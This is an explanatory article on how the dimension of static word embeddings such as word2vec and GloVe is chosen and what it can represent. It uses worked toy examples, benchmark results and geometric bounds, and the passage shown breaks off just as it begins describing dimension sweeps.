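# Choosing and interpreting the dimension of static word embeddings

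## What word vectors are and where their dimension comes from

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed list of numbers, called the word's vector. The length of the list is the embedding's dimension. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words appear near which others, and words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The best-known table of this kind, released with Google's *word2vec* software in 2013, has 300 dimensions and covers 3 million words and phrases. "Static" means that a word's vector is the same in every sentence, so "bank" has a single vector for both its river and money senses. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) defines static embeddings by contrast with contextual models such as BERT, which usually produce several vectors for the same word.

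Whoever trains the word vectors chooses their dimension beforehand. A larger dimension takes more memory. A table of 3 million words with 300 four-byte numbers per word takes up 3.6 gigabytes. The dimension also affects what the vectors can express, which is easiest to see in a table of counts.

### Counting the company a word keeps

All the methods in this field rest on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) credits the hypothesis to the linguist Zellig Harris. A co-occurrence matrix records these contexts as counts, with a row for each word, a column for each context word, and a cell for how often the two appeared within a few words of each other. For the invented excerpt below, suppose the whole corpus yields 10,000 word-context pairs and each of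 the eight words takes part in 200 of them.

| | kitten | puppy | passenger | cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 32 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| dog | 8 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| car | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| truck | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Raw counts are a poor guide to meaning, because common words turn up next to everything. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, point out that co-occurrences with "the" or "and" can dominate a comparison between two words while conveying little about either. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) removes the effect of frequency by comparing each count with what chance would produce:

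PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) · |D| / ( #(w) · #(c) ) ]

Here #(w, c) is the count in the cell, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for the word and the context, and |D| is the number of pairs in the corpus. For "cat" and "kitten", chance predicts 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 meetings. The corpus has 32, which is eight times as many, and the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3. "Cat" and "puppy" meet twice as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is 1. "Cat" and "cargo" meet exactly as often as chance predicts, for a PMI of 0. The corner now looks like this:

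| | kitten | puppy | passenger | cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Most pairs of words never occur together in a real corpus, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The usual fix is positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with 0. Levy and Goldberg offer an intuition for why this crude fix works: people easily think of "snow" as going with "Canada" but struggle to name words that don't go with "Canada", such as "desert". They also note an exception in grammar, where it is informative that some words rarely occur together. For example, verbs hardly ever follow "the" or "a".

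Each row of the PMI table is already a word vector, though a very long one. In Levy and Goldberg's experiment on English Wikipedia, the table had 189,533 columns.

### From a wide table to k numbers

Singular value decomposition (SVD) shortens the rows. It rewrites any matrix M as a sum of independent patterns, M = U D Vᵀ. U has a row for each word and a column for each pattern, and records how much each word takes part in each pattern. V does the same for the contexts. D is a diagonal matrix that holds the strengths of the patterns, the singular values, from strongest to weakest. The small PMI table is simple enough to decompose by hand:

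| Pattern | Strength | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Pattern 1 picks out the animals and pattern 2 the vehicles. Pattern 3 tells cats from dogs, and pattern 4 cars from trucks. If one keeps only the k strongest patterns and discards the rest, the result is the closest approximation to the original table, in squared error, that k patterns can give. Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, write the general recipe for the word vectors as

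E = U_k D_k^α

U_k is the first k columns of U, and D_k is the k-by-k corner of D that holds the k largest singular values. The exponent α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much more the strong patterns count than the weak ones. E is the finished embedding, with one row of k numbers for each word, so its dimension k is the number of patterns kept.

With α = 1, setting k = 2 gives "cat" and "dog" the same vector, (2.83, 0), and "car" and "truck" the same vector, (0, 2.12). No later calculation can distinguish "cat" from "dog", because their rows are identical. With k = 3, "cat" and "dog" get different vectors, (2.83, 0, 1.41) and (2.83, 0, −1.41), but "car" and "truck" still share one. All four words have different vectors only when k = 4.

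So k = 4 is the right choice for these invented counts, but pattern 4 depends on small differences between them. "Car" appeared with "passenger" 16 times and with "cargo" 8 times, and "truck" did the reverse. If four of the 16 had been with the other context word instead, for both "car" and "truck", the two rows would be identical and the pattern would disappear. In a real corpus, the weak patterns include many differences of this size. Some reflect the language, and others are accidents of which texts the corpus included.

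To see what α does one needs a score of likeness, and the standard one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a · b / ( ‖a‖ ‖b‖ )

The numerator is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching numbers), and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. In the word2vec release notes, the nearest neighbours of "france" are "spain" at 0.68 and "belgium" at 0.67. In the toy example with k = 3, "cat" and "dog" score 0.6 when α = 1, 0.33 when α = 0.5 and 0 when α = 0, because a smaller exponent gives the cat-dog contrast more weight relative to what the two animals share. Levy and Goldberg set α to 0.5 to treat words and contexts alike. They found that it worked much better than 1 on tests of meaning but acknowledged that they had no theoretical explanation.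 Yin and Shen later linked α to overfitting.

The oldest embedding method in the family is latent semantic analysis (LSA). Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues devised it in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990) to help people find documents that do not contain the exact words of their query. They used documents as columns instead of neighbouring words, and kept about 100 patterns.

### Skip-gram and GloVe as approximate factorisations

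The methods that made word vectors popular do not appear to decompose anything. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram, which runs through the text and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words around it. The usual version adds negative sampling, from a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013). For every real pair of word and neighbour, the program draws a few random pairs, then raises the inner product of the real pair and lowers it for the random ones. Every word has two vectors, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a context, and users normally keep only the word vectors.

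Levy and Goldberg worked out what this procedure aims at. Write x for the inner product of a word vector and a context vector, N for the number of times the pair occurs, N₀ for the number chance would predict, and m for the number of random pairs drawn per real pair. The pair's contribution to the training objective is

N · log σ(x) + m · N₀ · log σ(−x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The contribution peaks where its slope is zero, at N · σ(−x) = m · N₀ · σ(x). Because σ(x) / σ(−x) equals e^x, this gives e^x = N / (m · N₀), and therefore

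x = log(N / N₀) − log m = PMI − log m

So skip-gram is looking for two sets of vectors whose inner products reproduce the PMI table, shifted down by a constant.

The derivation assumes that every inner product can take its own best value, which requires a very large dimension. With only a few hundred numbers per word, the inner products constrain one another and can't all reach their best values. Skip-gram gives more weight to fitting frequent pairs, whereas plain SVD weights every cell equally. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this weighting explains why skip-gram did better on analogies even though SVD matched it on word similarity. They also measured how far skip-gram's objective ended up from its optimum when trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. With one random pair per real pair, the gap was 31.4% at 100 dimensions, 29.4% at 500 and 7.4% at 1,000. With fifteen random pairs per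 real pair, it was 7.8% at 100 dimensions and 6.0% at 1,000. How much the dimension limits the fit therefore also depends on other settings, such as the number of random pairs.

GloVe works from the counts directly. Pennington and colleagues began with ratios: in a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely, while for "water" and "fashion", which do not discriminate between the two, the ratio is close to 1. They wanted differences between vectors to capture such ratios, and this led them to the condition

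w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j ≈ log X_ij

where X_ij is a co-occurrence count, w and w̃ are word and context vectors, and the b's are one extra number per word and per context. Those extra numbers can absorb overall frequency, which is the job of the denominator in PMI. GloVe fits the condition by least squares. Cells with a count of zero get no weight, and the weight rises with the count up to a ceiling at 100.

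SVD of a PMI table, skip-gram and GloVe therefore all approximate a large table of association strengths using a small number of values per word, and that number is the dimension. SVD orders the patterns it finds by strength, so the first 100 columns of a 300-dimensional embedding are the 100-dimensional embedding. Skip-gram and GloVe don't order their columns this way, so their vectors can't be shortened just by dropping the last columns.

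### Rotation invariance and principal components

The order is missing because rotating the vectors doesn't change their lengths, angles or inner products. For example, rotating the toy vectors for k = 2 by 45 degrees moves "cat" from (2.83, 0) to (2, 2) and "car" from (0, 2.12) to (−1.5, 1.5). Cosine similarities stay the same, and so do the results of any test based on them. Because of this rotation invariance, Yin and Shen treat two embeddings that differ only by a rotation as the same embedding.

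The rotation does change the coordinates. Before it, one could label the first coordinate "animal" and the second "vehicle". Afterwards, each coordinate is a blend of the two, though the table holds the same information. Skip-gram's objective depends on the vectors only through inner products between word and context vectors, so rotating both sets together leaves the fit unchanged. Whatever the dimension, the objective therefore gives no reason to prefer axes that a person could name.

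Principal component analysis (PCA) can be applied to trained word vectors to find directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. It subtracts the average vector, finds the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping all the directions only rotates the centred vectors, but keeping just the first two lets them be plotted on a page. Mikolov and Sutskever's paper has a famous plot of 1,000-dimensional skip-gram vectors reduced this way, with countries on one side and their capitals on the other, although the training included no explicit information about what a capital is.

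### How researchers score an embedding

A word similarity test uses pairs of words that people have rated for similarity. The tester computes the cosine similarity of each pair's vectors and compares the resulting ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. WordSim353 has 353 pairs and MEN has 3,000. MTurk771 has 771 pairs, rated by paid online workers. SimLex999 uses a stricter sense of similarity than relatedness, and embeddings do worse on it. One reason is that antonyms tend to appear in similar contexts, which gives them similar vectors. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, examined the ten pairs on which one of their new embeddings differed most from the human ratings. All ten were antonyms, such as "agree" and "argue", whose vectors were too close together.

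In an analogy test, a program must find the missing word in "man is to woman as king is to ...". It computes vector(woman) − vector(man) + vector(king) and returns the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding the three words in the question. Mikolov and Corrado's team built the standard set, often called the Google analogy test, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. Only the exact answer counts, so a synonym is an error. About 2,500 of the questions are built from 68 American cities and their states, so an embedding can gain or lose several points on geography alone.

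### How 300 became customary

Using 300 dimensions was proposed long before word2vec. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) argued that LSA could imitate how schoolchildren learn vocabulary if it extracted "the right number of dimensions (e.g., 300)", and they supported that figure with a synonym test. Neural methods then started with fewer dimensions. In 2013, Mikolov and Corrado's team wrote that people were training vectors of only 50 to 100 dimensions on large amounts of text, and called that size insufficient.

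"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" reports better results with more than 300 dimensions. After one pass through 783 million words, skip-gram answered 49.2% of the analogy questions correctly at 300 dimensions and 55.5% at 600, but the larger model took two and a half days to train instead of one. The follow-up paper, "Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality", says that 300 dimensions gave good results and allowed quick comparisons of training methods. For its highest score on analogies between phrases, it used 1,000 dimensions and 33 billion words of training text.

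Yet the 300-dimensional vectors became the widely used ones. Google published a large table of them, trained on about 100 billion words of news. (According to a statement by Mikolov reproduced on Cultural Cartography, a site that documents text datasets, these vectors came from continuous bag of words, a related method that predicts a word from its neighbours, and not from skip-gram, as many users assume.) In its release notes, Google advised that more dimensions are usually better, "but not always". Pennington and colleagues used 300 for most of their comparisons in 2014, although their accuracy curve showed diminishing returns above about 200. Facebook's widely used fastText vectors also have 300 dimensions. Yin and Shen think the habit may simply reflect the influence of word2vec. The record fits that explanation, since 300 began as a convenient compromise for skip-gram and GloVe, and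 no experiment in their founding papers singled it out.

### Where static vectors are still in use

Large language models have replaced word vectors for most of their 2014 uses, but people still train static word vectors. Carlson and colleagues write that these are useful in settings with few resources, in models that have to run with little compute, and in research that needs representations people can inspect. The 2014 GloVe vectors were also out of date and had no entry for "covid". The new vectors come in 50, 100, 200 and 300 dimensions, trained on 11.9 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) of Wikipedia and newswire, along with a 300-dimensional set trained on 220 billion tokens of mostly web text.

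In *Sparse PPMI Graph Averaging for Random Indexing Embeddings*, Loganathan, Anand and colleagues (2026) built vectors from a small corpus of fairy tales, 1.4 million tokens long. They started with random indexing, which gives each word a random code of 200 numbers, all but eight of them zero. A word's vector is the sum of its neighbours' codes, so its dimension is the length of the code, not a count of patterns. Averaging each vector with those of strongly associated words, and then rescaling the coordinates, raised accuracy on 272 family analogies from 19.4% to 30.7%. The same treatment lowered accuracy by six points on a separate set of 40 general questions, and the team claims no general improvement. Every method they compared had 200 dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show whether 200 suits so small a corpus.

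Choosing a dimension is difficult because adding dimensions can help one task much more than another. Carlson and colleagues' Wikipedia and newswire vectors scored 45.5% on the Google analogy test with 50 dimensions and 71.8% with 300, which take six times as much memory. The team then used the same vectors in a program that finds the names of people, places and organisations in news from around the world. The program scored 84.6 out of 100 with 50 dimensions, 85.7 with 200 and 84.9 with 300.

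A short vector takes little memory and computation but merges words that differ, as "cat" and "dog" merged at k = 2. Lengthening the vector keeps more of the differences, but it also captures chance patterns in the corpus that don't hold for the language in general. At either length, the individual coordinates have no reliable meaning.

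## What a given number of dimensions can represent

In the toy example, "cat" and "dog" merged in two dimensions, and keeping all the words apart took four. The minimum number of dimensions for a real vocabulary depends on what the vectors have to preserve. Keeping words apart takes very few dimensions, but holding a group of words at exactly equal distances takes almost one per word. Making every group of words retrievable by some query takes a number that grows with the size of the group.

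### Words at exactly equal distances

Three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another if they form an equilateral triangle. Adding a fourth point requires a third dimension, where the four form a regular tetrahedron. In general, m points at exactly equal distances from one another need at least m − 1 dimensions.

Patel and Bhattacharyya (2017), in *Towards Lower Bounds on Number of Dimensions for Word Embeddings*, used this fact to derive a minimum dimension from a corpus. They began with a corpus of four sentences: "I like cats", "I love dogs", "I hate rats" and "I rate bats". Each verb occurs once with "I" and once with its own animal, so any two verbs' rows in the co-occurrence matrix differ in exactly two cells and lie √2 apart. The four verbs therefore form a regular tetrahedron. In skip-gram embeddings trained on these sentences, the distances between the verbs were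 very uneven in one dimension (standard deviation 0.94, mean 0.94), still uneven in two (0.80 and 1.77) and nearly equal in three (0.10 and 2.63).

An artificial corpus with 15 such verbs, which in theory requires 14 dimensions, gave the same result on a larger scale. The standard deviation of the distances fell with each added dimension up to 14, from 0.358 at 7 dimensions to 0.111 at 13 and 0.044 at 14, and did not fall further after that.

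For a real corpus, the method compares the rows of the co-occurrence matrix by cosine similarity and finds the largest group of words in which every pair has the same similarity. In the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English, that group had 62 words. Patel and Bhattacharyya then used a table of equiangular lines, which lists the largest number of lines through the origin that can all meet at the same angle in each dimension. According to the table, the limit is 61 lines in 18 dimensions and 76 in 19, so they put the minimum for the Brown corpus at 19. To test this, they trained skip-gram vectors with 1 to 35 dimensions and scored them on word similarity, analogies and sorting words into categories. They reported that scores rose until about 19 dimensions and then levelled off, though earlier in some tests.

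Using that table is a mistake, however, because equiangular lines ignore the sign of the cosine. Lines at 60 degrees count as equiangular whether the vectors along them have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5, which cosine similarity treats as opposites. If 62 vectors all share the same cosine, sign included, the matrix of their inner products has a rank of at least 61, so the vectors need at least 61 dimensions. Skip-gram therefore reached its best scores at 19 dimensions without satisfying the method's own criterion. The scores probably levelled off because a million words of text may contain only a few patterns reliable enough to help. Exact ties in similarity also tend to come from rare words with few neighbours, and an embedding loses little by breaking those ties.

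### Words that only have to stay apart

If the distances no longer have to be exactly equal, the required dimension falls sharply. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, proved a bound on this dimension for multilingual models, where each language has one vector and every pair of vectors must be neither too close together nor too far apart. The geometry is the same if the vectors represent words.

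The argument places L points on a sphere, with the angle between any two points limited to a permitted range. Caps centred on the points, each with a radius of half the smallest permitted angle, cannot overlap. As the dimension grows, each cap covers an exponentially smaller share of the sphere, so the number of points that fit grows at most exponentially. The lower bound comes from adding points inside one larger cap, small enough that no two points in it are too far apart, until no more fit. Caps centred on these points, with the smallest permitted angle as their radius, must then cover the larger cap. The number of points is therefore at least the larger cap's area divided by the area of one of these smaller caps, and this ratio also grows exponentially with the dimension. Together, the two bounds show that the dimension needed for L points grows in proportion to log L.

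Bafna and colleagues showed that 7,000 points fit in 30 dimensions with every pairwise cosine between 0.9 and 0.99. All the points share one coordinate, √0.945, and the other 29 coordinates hold a random unit vector multiplied by √0.055. The cosine of two points is then 0.945 + 0.055c, where c is the cosine of their random parts, and it falls outside the range only if c is beyond ±9/11. The chance of this is about 3.3 in 100 million for each pair, so an average of 0.82 of the 24.5 million pairs will be out of range. Because this average is below 1, some arrangements have no such pairs. Making all the cosines exactly equal would require at least 6,999 dimensions.

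The same kind of calculation works for Google's table of 3 million words in 300 dimensions. For two random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, the chance of a cosine above 0.45 or below -0.45 is at most 1.3 in 10 trillion. The table has 4.5 trillion pairs, so the expected number of such pairs is at most 0.58. Because this is less than 1, all 3 million entries could be arranged in 300 dimensions with no two having a cosine above 0.45. Lack of room therefore cannot be the reason that "France" and "spain" have a cosine of 0.68 in that table.

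A random arrangement of words encodes no meaning. The logarithmic bound concerns only how many distinguishable positions a space has, and a useful embedding must also place related words near each other.

### Every group of k words as a search result

A vector search engine stores one vector per document, turns the user's query into another vector, and returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest inner products with the query vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines how many dimensions are needed for every set of k documents to be the top k for some query. The same condition for a word embedding would be that any k words, however unrelated, are the k best matches for some vector.

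Their theorem assumes vectors of length 1 and requires a clear gap: the worst match inside the set must score at least 2γ higher than the best match outside it. For n items, the dimension d must then satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k items. The proof resembles the one with caps. Two queries that return different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap, and all of these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes limits how many queries, and therefore how many sets, there can be. With 10,000 items and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 8 dimensions for sets of two and 33 for sets of ten.

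Wang, Yin and colleagues showed in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that, without a minimum gap, the required dimension grows in proportion to k and does not depend on the number of items. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) trace a construction with 2k + 1 dimensions to work from the 1980s and calculate the gap it guarantees. For sets of ten out of 10,000 items, their formula gives a gap γ of around 10⁻⁸⁶. A computer using ordinary four-byte numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits, could not rely on such a gap.

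The gap also has a maximum size. If k items lie at right angles to one another, a query of length 1 that points equally towards all of them scores 1/√k with each, and 0 with an item at right angles to them all. When n is much larger than k, no arrangement guarantees every set a noticeably larger gap than 1/√k. Bangachev and colleagues proved that a dimension of order k · log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for gaps of about this size. In Weller and colleagues' results, γ = 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which is impossible once k exceeds about 25. Their table lists minimum dimensions in the hundreds and thousands for k = 100 and k = 1,000, but no dimension would be enough for sets of those sizes.

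Word embeddings rarely have to produce every possible set of neighbours. If each of 10,000 words is used as a query for its ten nearest neighbours, the table has to produce only 10,000 correct sets out of about 3 × 10³³ possible ones. The bound matters more for people who build new queries by combining words, because the number of combinations grows quickly.

### Words as lists of attributes

An embedding with enough dimensions to represent a relation may still not capture it, because SVD keeps the strongest patterns in the table of word associations first. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) worked out which patterns are strongest for a simplified language in which everything can be calculated.

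In their model, a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, and every combination of attributes is a word. Each attribute k has a strength s_k between 0 and 1 and affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, where "yes" and "no" are equally common, two words that agree on attribute k meet 1 + s_k times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that disagree meet 1 − s_k times as often. The ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is the product of these factors over all attributes. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so that

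PMI(i, j) = δ + Σ_k γ_k · a_ik · a_jk, where γ_k = ½ log[(1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k)]

Here a_ik is +1 if word i has attribute k and −1 if it doesn't, γ_k is the attribute's weight in the PMI matrix (unrelated to the γ of the search bound), and δ is a constant. Each of the d attributes contributes a rank-one term, and so does the constant, so the PMI matrix has rank at most d + 1. With 20 attributes, the language has over a million words, but 21 dimensions are enough to represent its PMI matrix exactly.

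Take the four words of the famous analogy, with two attributes, "royal" (s = 0.6) and "female" (s = 0.2). "King" and "queen" agree on the first and disagree on the second, so they meet 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance predicts. "King" and "woman" disagree on both, for a ratio of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. With natural logarithms, the PMI table is

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
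| king | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.73 | −1.14 |
| queen | 0.25 | 0.65 | −1.14 | −0.73 |
| man | −0.73 | −1.14 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| woman | −1.14 | −0.73 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The constant δ is the average of the table, −0.24. Subtracting it from every cell leaves exactly two patterns, whose strengths (here the eigenvalues of the table) are 4γ for each attribute:

| Pattern | Strength | king | queen | man | woman |
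|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| royal | 2.77 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| female | 0.81 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each pattern by the square root of its strength gives the word vectors. With one dimension, "king" and "queen" are both 0.83, and "man" and "woman" are both −0.83. King − man + woman is then 0.83, which fits "king" and "queen" equally well and, in a larger vocabulary, would fit every other royal word too. With two dimensions, the vectors are (0.83, −0.45) for "king", (0.83, 0.45) for "queen", (−0.83, −0.45) for "man" and (−0.83, 0.45) for "woman". These four points form a parallelogram, and king − man + woman is now (0.83, 0.45), which matches only "queen" because the second dimension separates it from "king".

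Earlier theory did not settle how many dimensions an analogy needs. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives an exact condition for analogies to hold, but it assumes that the vectors reproduce the whole word-context matrix, which a few hundred dimensions can't do for a real vocabulary. Other theories assumed that meanings spread evenly in all directions, which would make the PMI table's patterns equally strong. Korchinski and colleagues point out that the strengths in real text vary widely. If they were equal, there would be no reason for one relation to be represented with fewer dimensions than another.

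The logarithm also matters. Without it, the table of ratios for the four words has a further pattern that contrasts "king" and "woman" with "queen" and "man", and including this pattern destroys the parallelogram. The pattern's strength depends on the product of the two attributes' strengths. In a language with many unequal attributes, the product for two strong attributes can exceed the strength of a weak one, so as the dimension grows, the embedding includes harmful patterns like this before it has all the useful ones. In simulations with eight attributes of widely varying strength, embeddings of the raw ratios stopped solving some analogies as the dimension grew, while embeddings of the PMI table solved all of them from eight dimensions upwards.

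### Noise, missing words and a test on Wikipedia

Real counts contain errors, so Korchinski and colleagues added a random number of typical size σ to every PMI value. In a vocabulary of V words, the strength of an attribute's pattern grows in proportion to V, whereas the strongest noise pattern grows only as 2σ√V. The attributes are therefore easier to distinguish from noise in a larger vocabulary, and the first dimensions still represent them. Each dimension after those adds a weak noise pattern, and together these patterns eventually make the analogies fail. They estimated that this happens at a dimension of order √V/σ, and their simulations agreed. For 256 words and σ = 0.1, that is around 160 dimensions, twenty times the number of attributes. Analogies therefore work over a wide range of dimensions above the minimum, but theories of an optimal dimension also have to consider losses outside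 analogies.

The model works without its false assumption that every combination of attributes is a word. With 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the 4,096 possible words at random, added noise, and still got excellent accuracy with 12 or more dimensions. The remaining words must far outnumber the attributes. They also analysed attributes with a neutral third value, since a word like "table" is neither male nor female. This adds one weaker pattern per attribute and leaves the contrast between the other two values intact.

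The test on real text used co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words from Wikipedia. Embeddings of increasing dimension were computed from these counts and scored on the 19,544 questions of the Google analogy test, which the study grouped into 13 families. To avoid logarithms of zero, 0.01 was first added to each ratio. Accuracy began to appear at low dimensions, rose as dimensions were added, and then levelled off. The PMI version outperformed the raw ratios, as the model predicts.

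Many theories would predict a curve that rises and levels off, so it is weak support for the model. In a second, more specific test, Korchinski and colleagues erased the co-occurrences of all the pairs in a family, such as "king" and "queen", from the Wikipedia table. If analogies depend on whole patterns across the vocabulary, this should hardly matter, since each word loses one entry out of thousands. Accuracy on that family barely fell, though at high dimensions the erased cells acted like noise and the analogies eventually broke down.

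### The order in which training learns patterns

SVD finds all its patterns in one calculation, while skip-gram improves its vectors gradually. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) showed in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that a model closely related to skip-gram also learns the strongest patterns first, one after another.

They simplified skip-gram until they could solve it exactly. Each word gets a single vector for both its roles, a polynomial replaces the original loss function and matches it closely while the vectors are short, and a special choice of weights makes all pairs of words count equally. Training then amounts to fitting the inner products of the vectors to a table with the entries

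M*(i, j) = 2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

where r is the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence. For pairs that meet about as often as chance predicts, this is almost the same as PMI with natural logarithms. It differs for pairs that never meet, where PMI is minus infinity and M* is only −2. That helps explain a puzzle about skip-gram. Its ideal inner products are PMI values, yet an ordinary least-squares fit to the PMI table gives much worse vectors, because the fit spends most of its capacity on the huge negative values of rare pairs.

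If the vectors start out very short, each pattern grows along an S-shaped curve and appears after a time of roughly

t = (1/λ) · ln(λ / v₀)

where λ is the pattern's strength in M* and v₀ is how much the vectors vary along it at the start. For the four royal and common words, the strengths in M* are 2.61 for "royal" and 0.71 for "female". With v₀ = 0.001, the first appears at time 3.0 and the second at time 9.2, in arbitrary units. In the meantime the model tells royalty from commoners but not women from men, just like the one-dimensional embedding above.

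A model with d dimensions learns patterns until it has d of them, so stopping training early has a similar effect to choosing a smaller dimension. A 300-dimensional table from a short training run could contain fewer than 300 learned patterns, with the remaining directions still close to their random starting values.

Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that it resembled word2vec in its course of learning, its final directions and its test scores. The strongest patterns were recognisable topics. This fits the attribute model only loosely, since a topic is broader than "royal" or "female", and Karkada and colleagues treat the relations behind analogies as more abstract concepts that take shape during training. The exact solution also depends on the special weights. For most other weights, they could not determine which patterns the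 model ends up with or in what order it learns them.

### Trees need fewer dimensions in curved space

All the counts so far assume flat (Euclidean) space. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, showed that hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, can store a hierarchy in far fewer dimensions. A tree where every node has two children has 1,024 nodes ten levels below the root. In a flat plane, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of 2πr, or about 63, which leaves 0.06 units for each node. In the hyperbolic plane, the circumference is 2π sinh r, or about 69,000, which leaves 68 units for each. Because this circumference grows exponentially with the radius, a tree can keep branching in two dimensions without running out of room.

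Nickel and Kiela represented hyperbolic space as the inside of a ball of radius 1, with the distance

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)] )

Near the edge of the ball, the denominator in the distance formula approaches zero, so two points that look close together are far apart. The root of a tree goes near the centre, and the leaves go near the edge. The experiment used the 82,115 nouns of WordNet, a hand-built lexical database that links each noun to more general ones, for example "dog" to "mammal". The vectors were trained to place linked nouns close together, then scored on how highly the true links ranked by distance, where 1 is a perfect score.

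| Space | Dimensions | Reproducing known links | Predicting held-out links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Flat | 200 | 0.168 | 0.490 |
| Hyperbolic | 5 | 0.823 | 0.825 |
| Hyperbolic | 200 | 0.870 | 0.855 |

Curvature explains only part of the difference. Nickel and Kiela also tested flat space with one learned shift added before measuring distance, which lets the score depend on which noun is more general. At 5 dimensions, this raised the flat score for known links from 0.024 to 0.517. The hyperbolic advantage can also disappear as dimensions are added. On a network of physicists linked by coauthorship, hyperbolic vectors reproduced the links with a score of 0.990 at 10 dimensions, against 0.522 for flat ones, but at 100 dimensions the scores were 0.999 and 0.998.

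These vectors were trained on lists of links rather than text, and Nickel and Kiela left word embeddings to future work. They used more than two dimensions partly because a text corpus may contain several overlapping hierarchies. Whether vectors trained on text are tree-like at all has to be measured.

### What extra dimensions cannot fix

The attribute model gives every word a single list of attributes, and Korchinski and colleagues name "bank" as a word that doesn't fit. Part of the difficulty with such words is geometric. If the vectors for "river" and "money" are at right angles, no vector can have a cosine above 0.71 with both. This is the ceiling of 1/√k from the search problem, with k = 2. For a word with four unrelated senses, the ceiling is 0.5. More dimensions give a static vector more ways to differ from those of other words, but they don't raise the ceiling, because the vector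 still has only one direction.

The attributes in the model are also independent, but in real language some may form hierarchies. Korchinski and colleagues leave that case open.

Training can also fail to find an arrangement that the dimension allows. Weller and colleagues tested this without any text, adjusting the vectors directly until every pair of items was the top two for some query. For 100 items this took more than 18 dimensions, although their own bound gives a minimum of 4 and the constructions without a gap need about 5. The training objective was part of the reason. They used InfoNCE, which compares each correct item with all the others at once. Bangachev and colleagues compared it with a sigmoid objective, which scores each query-item pair separately, as skip-gram with negative sampling does for word-context pairs. The sigmoid version succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

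On real questions, trained search models find far fewer of the right documents than their dimension allows. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors fixed and calculated the best possible query vector for each question. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these ideal queries found at least 95% of the right documents, even with a small 768-dimensional model. The trained models' own query vectors rarely found more than half. On BRIGHT, a collection of questions that require reasoning, the small model found 96% of the right documents for questions it had trained on and 15% for new ones.

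A static table never has to produce a vector for a new question, so it avoids that failure. The 15-verb experiment is a more direct test of whether skip-gram uses the dimensions available to it. The distances became nearly equal as soon as the vectors had the necessary 14 dimensions, but the corpus had no noise and only one kind of relation to learn.

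## Choosing the dimension by training and testing several sizes

Geometry can give a minimum dimension, but it can't tell which size will work best on a real corpus. The usual way to find out is to train several sizes and test them, which is known as a sweep or grid search:

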